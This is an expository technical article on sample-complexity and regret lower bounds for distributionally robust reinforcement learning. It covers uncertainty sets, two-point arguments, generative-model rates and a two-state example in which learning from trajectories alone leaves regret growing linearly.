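# Lower bounds on samples and regret for robust reinforcement learning with interactive data collection

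## Robust Markov decision processes and how lower bounds are proved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its decisions by trial and error. The learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. Collecting this experience in the environment where the policy will be used can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In fields such as health care, inventory control and autonomous driving, the usual remedy is to train the policy in a simulated environment and then deploy it in the real one, as Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. The two environments rarely match exactly, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Customers may order more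 than they did in the simulator, or a road may be more slippery, and a policy that relies on the simulator's details can then perform badly.

Robust reinforcement learning deals with the gap by looking for the policy with the best guaranteed performance across a set of environments close to the simulator, rather than the policy that does best in the simulator itself. This guarantee may require more training data, and theorists bound the amount from two sides. An upper bound gives an amount of data that is enough for a particular algorithm, while a lower bound shows that no algorithm can succeed with less than a certain amount.

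### The model

An episodic Markov decision process has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the learner sees the state s, picks an action a, collects a reward R_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s' with probability P*_h(s' | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode, so it lies between 0 and H.

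In a standard Markov decision process, the same transition probabilities P* govern training and deployment. In a robust Markov decision process, P* describes only the nominal environment, where the learner trains. The robust set, which many papers call the uncertainty set, contains all transition probabilities within a distance ρ, called the radius, of P*. The robust value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst transition probabilities in this set, and an optimal robust policy maximizes this value. The learner knows ρ and the distance measure but not P*.

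We can picture robustness as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the transitions that make it perform worst. Most of the theory assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other. This assumption can be too pessimistic. If a single physical quantity such as friction drives all the uncertainty, rectangularity still allows friction to be high in one state and low in the next, which would not happen in a real environment.

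Theorists accept this because rectangularity makes the robust value computable. Since the adversary's choices do not interact, the worst case for a whole episode splits into separate worst cases for each step, and one can work backwards from the end. Set the value after step H to zero. Then, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1,

V_h(s) = max_a { R_h(s, a) + min_P Σ_s' P(s') · V_{h+1}(s') },

where P ranges over the distributions within distance ρ of P*_h(· | s, a). This is the robust Bellman equation. With ρ = 0 the minimum disappears and the ordinary Bellman equation remains.

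### Three balls

What the adversary can do depends on how one measures the distance between a candidate distribution P and the nominal P*. Three measures dominate the literature:

- Total variation (TV): ½ Σ |P(s') − P*(s')|, the amount of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Chi-squared: Σ (P(s') − P*(s'))² / P*(s').
- Kullback–Leibler (KL): Σ P(s') ln(P(s') / P*(s')).

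A two-outcome example brings out the difference. Suppose an action leads to a good state of value 1 or a bad state of value 0, and the bad state has nominal probability b. The adversary wants to raise b as far as the ball allows. In the TV ball the new probability is simply b + ρ. In the chi-squared ball it is b + √(ρ·b(1 − b)). The KL ball has no closed formula, but for small b the result is roughly ρ divided by a logarithm of 1/b. (All three stop at 1.) For ρ = 0.1 the worst-case probabilities of the bad state are:

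| Nominal probability b | TV | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.195 | 0.257 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row matters most for what follows, because it shows that only the TV ball contains distributions that put probability on an outcome of nominal probability zero. The chi-squared and KL formulas divide by the nominal probability, so any such distribution is infinitely far away. A KL ball can still make rare outcomes much more likely. In the third row, an outcome that occurs once in a million nominal transitions can occur about once in 84 in the worst case. The same radius also allows different changes in different balls, so comparing bounds at equal ρ requires care.

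The choice of ball can change the best action. Suppose one action leads to a state of value 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state of value 0, while a second action always leads to a state of value 8.5. The nominal averages are 9 and 8.5. A TV adversary with ρ = 0.1 lowers them to 8 and 7.65, since it can divert even the second action's certain transition to the state of value 0, so the first action remains better. A chi-squared adversary lowers the first average to about 8.05 but leaves the second at 8.5, so the second action becomes better.

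Whether the TV ball reaches new states is partly a matter of definition. Much earlier work, as Lu and colleagues point out, treated TV as one of the "f-divergences", a family of distances built on the ratio P/P*, and so required P to stay within the outcomes that P* allows. Lu and colleagues drop this requirement and show that the worst-case average of a value function V over the TV ball still has a convenient form:

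max_η { E_P*[min(V, η)] − ρ · (η − min V)₊ }.

Here η is a cap on the values and (x)₊ means x if positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is an average under the nominal distribution, which nominal samples can estimate. The second contains the lowest value over all states, including states that the nominal transitions never reach. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states all three balls with the restriction on outcomes, but its TV algorithm takes the minimum over every state, as in the formula for the unrestricted ball. For KL the corresponding expression is max_ν { −ν ln E_P*[exp(−V/ν)] − νρ }, which involves only the nominal distribution. The paper also treats a regularised variant, in which the adversary may pick any transitions but incurs a penalty proportional to their divergence from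 the nominal ones.

### Ways of getting data

The above leaves open how the learner gets information about P*. Papers study three ways, which differ in what determines which states appear in the data.

With a generative model, the learner chooses any state, action and step and receives a next state drawn from P*. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from a simulator in the everyday sense, a human-made environment run from its start state, although other authors use "simulator" for both. With a fixed dataset (the offline setting), the learner gets a batch of past transitions and cannot collect more. Guarantees then depend on a coverage assumption, which is that the batch contains enough data on the states that matter in deployment. With interactive data collection, the learner sees only the trajectories that its own policies produce in the nominal environment. Each trajectory begins at the start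 state, so the learner must reach a distant state to learn about it.

Most practical robust training collects data through interaction, which is the hardest of the three settings to analyse. Some early theory on online robust learning avoided this difficulty by assuming access to exploratory policies that visit every state and action often enough.

### Samples and regret

Sample complexity is the number of episodes K that an algorithm needs to return a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. Units vary between papers. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) counts the K·H individual steps, where H is the number of steps per episode, so its figures are larger by a factor of H.

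The other yardstick is robust regret. Write V(π) for the robust value of policy π from the start state, π* for the best robust policy and π_k for the policy that the learner runs in episode k. Then

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V(π*) − V(π_k) ].

The learner never observes the robust regret. It runs π_k in the nominal environment and collects nominal rewards, but the regret depends on what π_k would have earned under the worst transitions in the robust set. A policy can therefore collect the maximum reward in every training episode and still add a large amount to the regret each time. Robust regret doesn't measure reward lost during training, and it is mainly used to derive sample complexity bounds.

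A regret bound gives a sample bound if the algorithm returns one of its K policies uniformly at random after K episodes. The expected gap between that policy's robust value and the best robust value is Regret(K)/K. If the regret is at most C√K, the expected gap is at most C/√K, which is at most ε once K reaches C²/ε². Lu and colleagues' algorithm ends with this random draw.

A lower bound on regret can also give a lower bound on samples. Suppose a learner could return a policy with expected gap ε after n episodes. It could then run that policy in every later episode, and its total regret over K episodes would be at most nH + εK. So if, for every K, every algorithm has regret of at least cK on some problem in a family, then no number of episodes is enough to guarantee an expected gap below c on every problem in that family.

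### Two protocols

In the setting described so far, the nominal environment stays fixed during training, and the adversary matters only when the policy is evaluated. In a second protocol, an adversary chooses the transitions while the agent acts, possibly different ones in each episode, so the worst case appears in the training data. This protocol also needs a different performance benchmark. One option is hindsight regret, the gap to the single policy that would have done best over the episodes that occurred. Another is the maximin value, the best reward an agent can guarantee against every adversary the model allows. Results do not automatically carry over between the two protocols, even when both are called robust learning. A third problem is corruption of training data, in which someone tampers with the learner's observations but the goal is still to perform well in the clean environment.

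### The two-point argument

A proof that no algorithm can succeed must also cover algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Such proofs usually construct a hard instance, a small family of problems that generate very similar data but require different policies.

Take two problems, M₀ and M₁, such that no policy is within ε of optimal in both. A learner that returned a good policy in either case would thereby reveal which problem it faced. So it can do no better than a statistician who looks at the same data and guesses. Let D₀ and D₁ be the distributions of everything the learner sees in the two problems. For any guessing rule,

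Pr(wrong in M₀) + Pr(wrong in M₁) ≥ 1 − TV(D₀, D₁) ≥ 1 − √(KL(D₀, D₁)/2).

The first inequality holds because the TV distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D₀ and D₁ assign to the same event, and "the rule outputs M₁" is one such event. The second, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the TV distance using the KL divergence, which is useful because KL divergences add over independent observations. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford use the same two inequalities to introduce lower bounds for sequential decisions.

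For example, consider guessing from its tosses whether a coin is fair or lands heads with probability 0.51. The KL divergence between the two possibilities is at most 4 × 0.01² = 0.0004 for one toss and at most 0.4 for a thousand. With a thousand tosses, the two error probabilities therefore sum to at least 1 − √0.2, about 0.55, so the guess is wrong more than a quarter of the time for at least one of the coins. In general, detecting a bias of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

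In reinforcement learning the observations depend on each other, because earlier outcomes influence later actions. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove the identity that deals with this:

KL(D₀, D₁) = Σ_{h,s,a} E₀[N_h(s, a)] · KL(P⁰_h(· | s, a), P¹_h(· | s, a)),

where N_h(s, a) counts how often the learner takes action a in state s at step h, E₀ is the average under M₀, and P⁰ and P¹ are the transition probabilities of the two problems. Information about the difference between M₀ and M₁ arrives only on visits to the places where they differ.

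In robust learning, the data come from the nominal transitions, but the gap between policies is measured under the worst-case ones. If two problems differ only at a state that the nominal transitions never reach, every term of the sum in this formula is zero and the data have the same distribution in both problems. The learner is then wrong with probability at least one half on one of them after any number of episodes. This error causes a large loss if the worst-case transitions reach that state (support shift). If the learner can reach the state with probability at most p per episode, the required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

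### Many arms

Comparing two problems is often not enough to show how the difficulty of learning grows with the number of options, so theorists use the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state. In each of K rounds, the learner pulls one of N arms and receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean. Regret is how much less reward the learner collects than it would by always pulling the best arm. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, states the central result that, for some constant c, every algorithm has regret of at least c√(NK) on some problem. *bandit theory part i* (2016) traces this result to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire in 1995.

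The proof extends the coin example. It starts with a reference problem in which every arm pays 1 with probability ½. Over K rounds, the learner pulls some arm at most K/N times on average. The proof then raises that arm's mean to ½ + ε. This changes the distribution of the data by a KL divergence of at most 4ε²K/N, so by Pinsker's inequality the share of rounds spent on the arm rises by at most ε√(2K/N). Setting ε = √(N/K)/(4√2) limits this increase to one quarter. Since N is at least 2, the learner spent at most half its rounds on the arm in the reference problem. It therefore still misses the better arm in at least a quarter of rounds on average and loses ε each time. The expected regret is at least √(NK)/(16√2) when K is at least N. The choice of ε is a tradeoff, because a larger ε increases the loss from each mistake but makes the better arm easier to identify.

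Algorithms can achieve this rate. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a rule that plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a margin of √(2 ln K / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled so far. The rule's regret is of order √(NK log K), and later work removed the logarithmic factor.

### The benchmark for standard learning

When ρ = 0, the theory reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the required number of samples and the regret are known up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from embedding a bandit problem in a Markov decision process. In the construction of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, the agent begins in a waiting state, where it may stay for up to a third of the episode, and then descends a tree with A branches at each node and at least S/4 leaves. From a leaf, any action leads with probability ½ to a good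 state, which gives a reward of 1 per step late in the episode, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. One combination of leaf, action and step, unknown to the agent, raises the probability of reaching the good state slightly above ½.

Each episode tests exactly one combination, and there are on the order of HSA combinations, which act as the arms. Because the good state gives reward for at least a third of the episode, an advantage of order ε/H in probability adds about ε to the total reward. Detecting an advantage this small takes on the order of H²/ε² tests per combination. A returned policy can favour only one combination with probability above one half, so a learner that must succeed on every variant cannot skip many combinations. The total is therefore on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. The full theorem has an additional factor log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability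 of failure. The same family of problems gives a lower bound on regret of order √(H³SAK).

These bounds describe growth rates, and their constants are loose. For 9 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.5, the expression H³SA/ε² is 1.44 million. The constant in the theorem is 1/3456, so with a failure probability of 5%, the lower bound is about 1,250 episodes.

Regret bounds that look identical can differ by a factor of H inside the square root, depending on what T counts. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the bound as √(H²SAT), where T is the total number of steps, so T = HK and the bound equals √(H³SAK). Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also write √(H²SAT), but their T is the number of episodes, and the formula covers the easier case in which transitions are the same at every step.

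*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm can match the lower bound for any number of episodes K, with regret of order √(SAH³K) up to logarithmic factors. It therefore needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² single transitions, to find an ε-optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues note that even a generative model cannot improve on this order of transitions. Earlier methods matched the lower bound only after a long initial phase, which for the well-known algorithm UCBVI was at least S³AH³ episodes.

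In standard reinforcement learning, a learner that can only collect data along its own trajectories needs no more data, up to logarithmic factors, than one that can query any state. Intuitively, a state that is hard to reach in training is equally hard to reach in deployment, so knowing little about it barely affects performance. He et al. observe that this reasoning fails in robust problems, because the worst-case transitions may lead often to a state that the learner has almost never seen.

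## The cost of robustness when any state can be queried

Robust learning from trajectories could be hard because the robust value might be more difficult to estimate than the ordinary value, or because the learner might be unable to reach the states that determine the robust value. A generative model removes the second problem by letting the learner query any state, so any additional samples needed compared with ordinary reinforcement learning must be due to the robust objective itself.

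Most of these results concern problems without a fixed end. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the episode length H. With γ = 0.99, for example, values lie between 0 and 100. The returned policy must be within ε of optimal from every starting state. Ordinary learning then takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. This is one factor of the horizon fewer than the SAH⁴/ε² transitions needed in the episodic problem, because the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the learner has to estimate only one set.

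### Total variation

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, settle the question for TV sets. Their algorithm draws N samples from every state and action, uses the observed frequencies as an estimate of P*, and solves the robust Bellman equation for the ball around that estimate. Their upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, at

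min{1/(1 − γ), 1/ρ} · SA/((1 − γ)²ε²).

This is the ordinary rate when ρ is below 1 − γ. When ρ is larger, robust learning needs fewer samples than ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99, a radius of ρ = 0.1 reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 10, and ρ = 0.5 reduces it by a factor of about 50.

The explanation is that a TV adversary makes the states more alike. Let M and m be the highest and lowest optimal robust values over all states. From any state and action, the adversary can follow the nominal transitions with probability 1 − ρ and jump to the state of value m with probability ρ. This stays within the ball, so even the best state satisfies

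M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)M + ρm].

Rewards are never negative, so m ≥ γm. Subtracting this from the first inequality gives M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)(M − m), and hence

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γρ).

For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the spread is at most 9.2, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. In an episode of H steps, the spread is at most min{H, 1/ρ} by the same argument. Intuitively, the advantage of starting in a good state lasts only until the adversary's first jump, which comes after 1/ρ steps on average. The argument requires the unrestricted TV ball, in which the adversary can reach the worst state from anywhere.

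A smaller spread D means less noise in the learner's estimates. For each state and action, the learner uses N samples to estimate the average value of the next state, with an error of about √(variance/N), and these errors accumulate over roughly L = 1/(1 − γ) steps. In an ordinary problem the variances along a trajectory add up to at most order L², but if values differ by no more than D, they add up to at most order LD. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the accumulated error is then at most of order √(L · LD/N) = L√(D/N). Keeping it below ε takes N = L²D/ε² samples per state and action, and substituting D = min{L, 1/ρ} gives the rate above.

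The matching lower bound is a two-point argument on a problem with two important states. The start state gives no reward, and the good state gives reward 1 per step. In the nominal model, the agent never leaves the good state. One action moves the agent from the start state to the good state with probability q and another does so with probability q − Δ, where q is a small multiple of max{1 − γ, ρ}, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The adversary lowers both probabilities by ρ and also sends the agent from the good state back to the start with probability ρ. By the Bellman equation, the better action is worth more by about Δ/((1 − γ)q), which equals ε if Δ = ε(1 − γ)q. Telling apart two probabilities near q that differ by Δ takes on the order of q/Δ² samples, which is 1/((1 − γ)²qε²). The learner needs this many samples from each of the SA state-action pairs, which gives the lower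 bound.

### Chi-squared sets

For chi-squared sets, Shi and colleagues find that robustness can cost more than ordinary learning. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, summarise the bounds as

- lower bound: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) · (1 + ρ/(1 − γ))
- upper bound: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) · (1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1 − γ)).

In this form, the upper and lower bounds match at the ordinary rate when ρ is below (1 − γ)², and they match again when ρ is at least 1. A chi-squared radius, unlike a TV radius, can exceed 1. Between these ranges, the bounds differ by a factor of at most about 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. At ρ = 1, both bounds are of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), so robust learning takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning.

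A small change to the two-state problem shows why robustness requires extra samples. The good state now leads only to itself. A chi-squared adversary cannot add new outcomes, so the good state lasts forever even in the worst case, and the spread of values can stay close to 1/(1 − γ). But the adversary can make the good state harder to reach by lowering the nominal probability of reaching it from q to q − √(ρq(1 − q)). This lowered probability falls to zero at q = ρ/(1 + ρ), and just above that point small differences in q matter a great deal.

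When γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, two actions that reach the good state with probabilities 0.51 and 0.52 have ordinary values of 98.06 and 98.09, since either action gets there within a few steps. In the worst case, the probabilities fall to about 0.010 and 0.020, and the values to about 50 and 67. A robust learner therefore has to detect the difference between 0.51 and 0.52, which an ordinary learner can ignore.

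The same argument gives the general rate. When the worst-case probability of reaching the good state is of order 1 − γ, changing that probability by Δ changes the value by about Δ/(1 − γ)². For ρ between 1 − γ and 1, the nominal probability q is of order ρ, and detecting a change of order Δ in q takes about ρ/Δ² samples. Setting Δ = ε(1 − γ)² gives ρ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples per state and action, which is the second term of the lower bound.

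### Kullback–Leibler sets

KL sets have a longer history of loose bounds. Some early upper bounds listed by Wang and colleagues contain the factor e^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Better analysis removed this factor, so the problem does not require it. The best upper bound before their paper was SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. Earlier lower bounds covered only some radii.

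Wang and colleagues give lower bounds for every radius, using an earlier result for ρ below 1 − γ. With B = SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for the ordinary rate, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Radius ρ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 − γ | B | B · (1 + min{e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min} + √ρ/(1 − γ)) |
| 1 − γ to 1 | B · max{1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p_min} | as above |
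| 1 to ln(1/p_min) | as above | B · (1/p_min + e^ρ/(1 − γ)) |
| ln(1/p_min) or more | SA/p_min | SA/p_min |

The last two terms in the lower bound come from two hard instances. In each case, a learner with fewer samples fails with probability above 1/8 on at least one of two problems. Both theorems assume that the learner draws the same number of samples from every state-action pair, which gives the factor SA. For radii up to 1, the term ρe^ρ/(1 − γ) has the same order as the extra term for chi-squared sets.

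The term with p_min, which has no counterpart in the TV or chi-squared rates, reflects how strongly a KL adversary magnifies the probability of rare outcomes. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.001 to 0.0375, or from 0.002 to 0.0456. An error of 0.001 in the learner's estimate then becomes an error of about 0.008 in the worst case, whereas in a TV ball it would remain 0.001. After N samples, the estimate of a small probability b is off by about √(b/N), and the adversary magnifies this error by roughly ρ/b, up to logarithms, to give ρ/√(bN). The number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows like ρ²/b, which matches the lower bound's dependence on the radius and the smallest probability.

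The required number of samples drops sharply when the radius ρ reaches ln(1/p_min). Just below this radius, e^ρ is close to 1/p_min and the lower bound is about SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²). Making an outcome of nominal probability b certain takes a KL divergence of ln(1/b), so at or above ln(1/p_min) the adversary can always force the worst outcome that can occur. The learner then needs to know only which outcomes can occur, not how likely they are. Seeing each of them once takes about 1/p_min draws per state and action, whatever the value of ε.

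The upper and lower bounds match at the ordinary rate when the radius ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, and at SA/p_min when ρ is at least ln(1/p_min). If p_min is at least 1 − γ, they also match for all radii from 1 to ln(1/p_min), at order e^ρSA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) up to logarithms. For smaller p_min they match only in the upper part of that interval, and the gap elsewhere can be large. The paper's introduction limits the gap to at most max{1/(1 − γ), (1 − γ)/p_min}, but the bounds in its tables can differ by more. For γ = 0.99, p_min = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.009, the introduction's limit is 10,000, while the tabulated bounds differ by a factor of about 95,000. The number of samples needed for robustness when the radius is small and some transitions are very rare is still an open question.

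### Average reward and uneven radii

The low sample requirement for TV sets depends on the radius being the same at every state and action. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) allow the radius to vary, with ρ as its maximum. They also replace discounted reward with the long-run average reward per step, which lies between 0 and 1. They assume that under every policy and all transitions in the robust set, the agent eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, so the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state.

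The starting state can still affect how much reward the agent collects before it settles down. The largest such difference under optimal behaviour, called the bias span, takes the place of the horizon. Let H₀ be the span in the nominal problem and H_ρ the span in the robust problem, both at least 1. Ordinary learning takes on the order of SAH₀/ε² samples. For robust learning, Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors in two regimes:

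- ε above order ρH₀: SA · min{H₀, H_ρ}/ε²
- ε below order ρH₀: SA · (min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρH_ρ²)/ε².

The boundary lies at ρH₀ because some policy that is optimal in the nominal environment loses at most ρH₀ in the worst case. If the target accuracy is coarser than that, solving the ordinary problem is enough. At finer accuracies the learner must account for the adversary, and the term ρH_ρ² appears. For H₀ = H_ρ = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this term is 1,000, so the robust problem takes about 11 times as many samples as the ordinary one. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the sample size needed for a 95% success rate grew linearly in ρ and quadratically in H_ρ, as this term does. They also give an algorithm that achieves the same rates without knowing either span.

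The value-spread argument reconciles this with the result of Shi and colleagues, which seems to conflict with it. If every state and action has radius ρ, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state from any state, so H_ρ is at most 1/ρ. Then ρH_ρ² is at most H_ρ, and the total is at most of order SA/(ρε²). This matches the rate of Shi and colleagues for radii above 1 − γ, once one rescales discounted values to rewards per step. If the adversary has no power at some states, the agent can stay in a good one indefinitely, as in the chi-squared example, so the spread need not shrink.

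### From queries to trajectories

All of these rates assume that the learner can query any state. For average reward, Yang and colleagues describe regret and sample complexity without such access as an open problem. In the episodic setting, Lu and colleagues give an example with a TV uncertainty set where a learner that can only interact with the environment has regret that grows linearly.

For TV sets with one radius throughout, a learner with a generative model, which can query every state, needs no more samples for the robust problem than for the ordinary one, up to logarithmic factors. Any extra difficulty under interaction therefore comes from access to data. With chi-squared and KL sets, and with TV radii that vary between states, the robust objective can itself increase the number of samples needed, even when every state can be queried. In those cases, a lower bound for interactive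 learning shows that interaction adds difficulty only to the extent that the bound exceeds the corresponding generative-model rate.

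## A two-state example in which regret grows linearly

The example by Lu and colleagues has only two states, two actions and three steps, with a total-variation (TV) robust set. Although it is small enough to solve by hand, no algorithm can learn it from trajectories.

### Two versions of one problem

The agent is in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives none. It starts in the good state, and in the nominal environment it stays there whatever it does. The choice of action matters only in the bad state at step 2, where one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q.

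The example has two versions, M₀ and M₁. In M₀, action 0 escapes from the bad state with the higher probability p, and in M₁, action 1 does. Everything else is the same. The learner may know the rewards, the radius ρ and even p and q, but not which version it faces.

For example, the good state could be a car driving normally, the bad state a skid, and the actions two ways of steering. The training road is always dry, so the car never skids in training, but the robust value also accounts for roads where it might skid.

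The robust set is the unrestricted TV ball, so the adversary can move the agent from the good state to the bad one. Lu and colleagues assume ρ ≤ q.

### The robust values

The robust Bellman equation gives the values from the last step backwards. At step 3 only the immediate reward remains, so the good state is worth 1 and the bad state is worth 0.

At step 2 the adversary tries to make the next state bad. From the good state, it can shift probability ρ to the bad state, which leaves a robust value of 1 + (1 − ρ) = 2 − ρ. From the bad state, it lowers the probability of escape by ρ, so the better action has robust value p − ρ and the worse action has q − ρ.

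At step 1 the agent is in the good state. The bad state is still the less valuable place to go next, so the adversary again moves probability ρ to it. If the policy takes the better action in the bad state with probability x, its robust value from the start is

1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρ · [x(p − ρ) + (1 − x)(q − ρ)].

Only the last term depends on the policy. Always taking the worse action instead of the better one lowers the robust value by ρ(p − q), because the adversary causes a skid with probability ρ and the wrong steering then costs p − q. With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the values are:

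| Situation | Formula | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, step 2 | 2 − ρ | 1.9 |
| Bad state, step 2, better action | p − ρ | 0.8 |
| Bad state, step 2, worse action | q − ρ | 0.4 |
| Start, better action in the bad state | 1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρ(p − ρ) | 2.79 |
| Start, worse action in the bad state | 1 + (1 − ρ)(2 − ρ) + ρ(q − ρ) | 2.75 |

In the nominal environment both policies earn exactly 3.

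Lu and colleagues derive the gap from a general inequality that also works for problems too large to write out. The robust value of the optimal robust policy exceeds that of another policy by at least the total loss from the other policy's choice of actions. This loss is measured by the other policy's own robust values, in the states reached by following the optimal robust policy under the transitions that are worst for it, and is added up over all steps. The difference can be larger than this total because the adversary may have a more damaging reply to the other policy. In the example, the only loss occurs in the bad state at step 2, which the worst-case transitions reach with probability ρ, so the inequality gives ρ(p − q) again.

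### Why more episodes do not help

Every training trajectory consists of three steps in the good state, each with a reward of 1, in both M₀ and M₁ and under every policy. A learner therefore cannot tell the two apart from the data.

The lower bound follows in a few lines. Let x_k be the average probability, over the learner's own randomness, that its policy in episode k takes action 0 in the bad state at step 2. Since the data are identical in the two versions, x_k is too. Action 0 is the better one in M₀ and the worse one in M₁, so the expected regret is

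- in M₀: ρ(p − q) · Σ_k (1 − x_k)
- in M₁: ρ(p − q) · Σ_k x_k.

The two sums add up to K, so the two regrets add up to ρ(p − q)K. At least one regret is therefore ρ(p − q)K/2 or more.

With the numbers above, every algorithm loses at least 0.02 per episode on average in one of the versions. That comes to a regret of at least 20 after a thousand episodes and 20,000 after a million.

The bound is exact for this pair of problems. A learner that steers by coin toss has a robust value of 2.77 in both versions, so its regret is 0.02 per episode in each. A learner that always takes action 0 has no regret in M₀ and a regret of 0.04 per episode in M₁. No learner can improve on the coin toss in both versions, however much memory or computing power it has.

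Unlike the bandit lower bound of order √(NK), this result uses the same two problems, with the same p and q, for every K. In the bandit proof, the better arm's advantage shrinks as K grows, because a learner would eventually detect a fixed advantage. By the conversion from regret to samples described earlier, no number of episodes can guarantee an expected gap below 0.02 in both versions. The coin toss achieves a gap of 0.02 without any data.

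These losses are small compared with a total value of 2.79. Larger values of ρ and p − q can raise them, but the condition ρ ≤ q < p < 1 keeps the bound ρ(p − q)/2 below ρ(1 − ρ)/2, which is at most 0.125. Even so, the theorem shows that the gap cannot shrink to zero.

A larger radius doesn't always increase the loss from choosing the wrong action. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this loss rises from 0.04 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.2 at ρ = 0.5. From that point on, the adversary can completely block escape under the worse action, so increasing ρ further reduces only the better action's chance of escape. The loss falls to 0.14 at ρ = 0.7 and to zero at ρ = 0.9, where the adversary can block escape under both actions. At ρ = 1 the robust set contains all transition probabilities, and Lu and colleagues note that the learner then needs no samples.

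### Twenty queries instead

A learner with a generative model can directly sample the next state after action 0 in the bad state at step 2. The next state is good with probability 0.9 in M₀ and 0.5 in M₁. Suppose the learner draws 20 samples and chooses M₀ if at least 15 are good, and M₁ otherwise. It then chooses wrongly with probability about 1.1% in M₀ and 2.1% in M₁. A wrong choice gives a gap of 0.04, so the expected gap is below 0.001 in both versions. A learner limited to trajectories cannot get the expected gap below 0.02 in both, even after a billion episodes.

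A learner that doesn't know p and q needs slightly more. It can query each action 25 times and choose the one that escaped more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, it chooses wrongly with probability at most e^(−25 × 0.4²), or about 1.8%. In general, the number of queries needed grows like 1/(p − q)².

This separation between interaction and a generative model does not occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. Querying a generative model is also efficient beyond this example, since the rate that Shi and colleagues proved holds for discounted problems with TV uncertainty sets in general.

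Lu and colleagues cite a bound of order C · H⁴S²A/ε² for fixed datasets, where the coefficient C reflects how well the data cover the states that matter in the worst case. A batch of recorded skids would therefore work as well as queries, but no amount of data from driving on the dry road would be enough, because without any skids C is infinite.

### Longer episodes

The three-step example gives regret of order ρK, but the theorem's bound is of order ρHK. Lu and colleagues get the extra factor of H by joining H copies of the example into one episode of 3H steps. The better action is the same in every copy.

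A plain sequence of copies would be awkward to analyse because a skid at the end of one copy would carry over into the next. The construction therefore changes the bad state at the first step of each copy so that it gives a reward of 1 and leads to the good state with probability 1, just as the good state does. Both states then have the same robust value at that step, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the agent between them, and every copy starts afresh.

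The robust value of the long episode is therefore the sum of the values of its copies. The nominal environment still keeps the agent in the good state throughout, so the learner again sees the same data in both versions. The regrets in the two versions add up to Hρ(p − q)K, so one of them is at least Hρ(p − q)K/2. For ten copies, or 30 steps, the best robust value is 27.9 and the average loss is at least 0.2 per episode. The loss remains about 0.7% of the total value however long the episode is.

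The expression ρHK omits the factor p − q. This factor can stay constant as long as ρ is bounded away from 1, but it must shrink as ρ approaches 1 because p and q both lie between ρ and 1.

### A ball that reaches new states

Lu and colleagues call the underlying problem the curse of support shift. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. From the good state, the support of the nominal transition distribution contains only the good state, while the support of the worst-case distribution also contains the bad state. The learner therefore needs a policy that covers both states but has data only from the good one.

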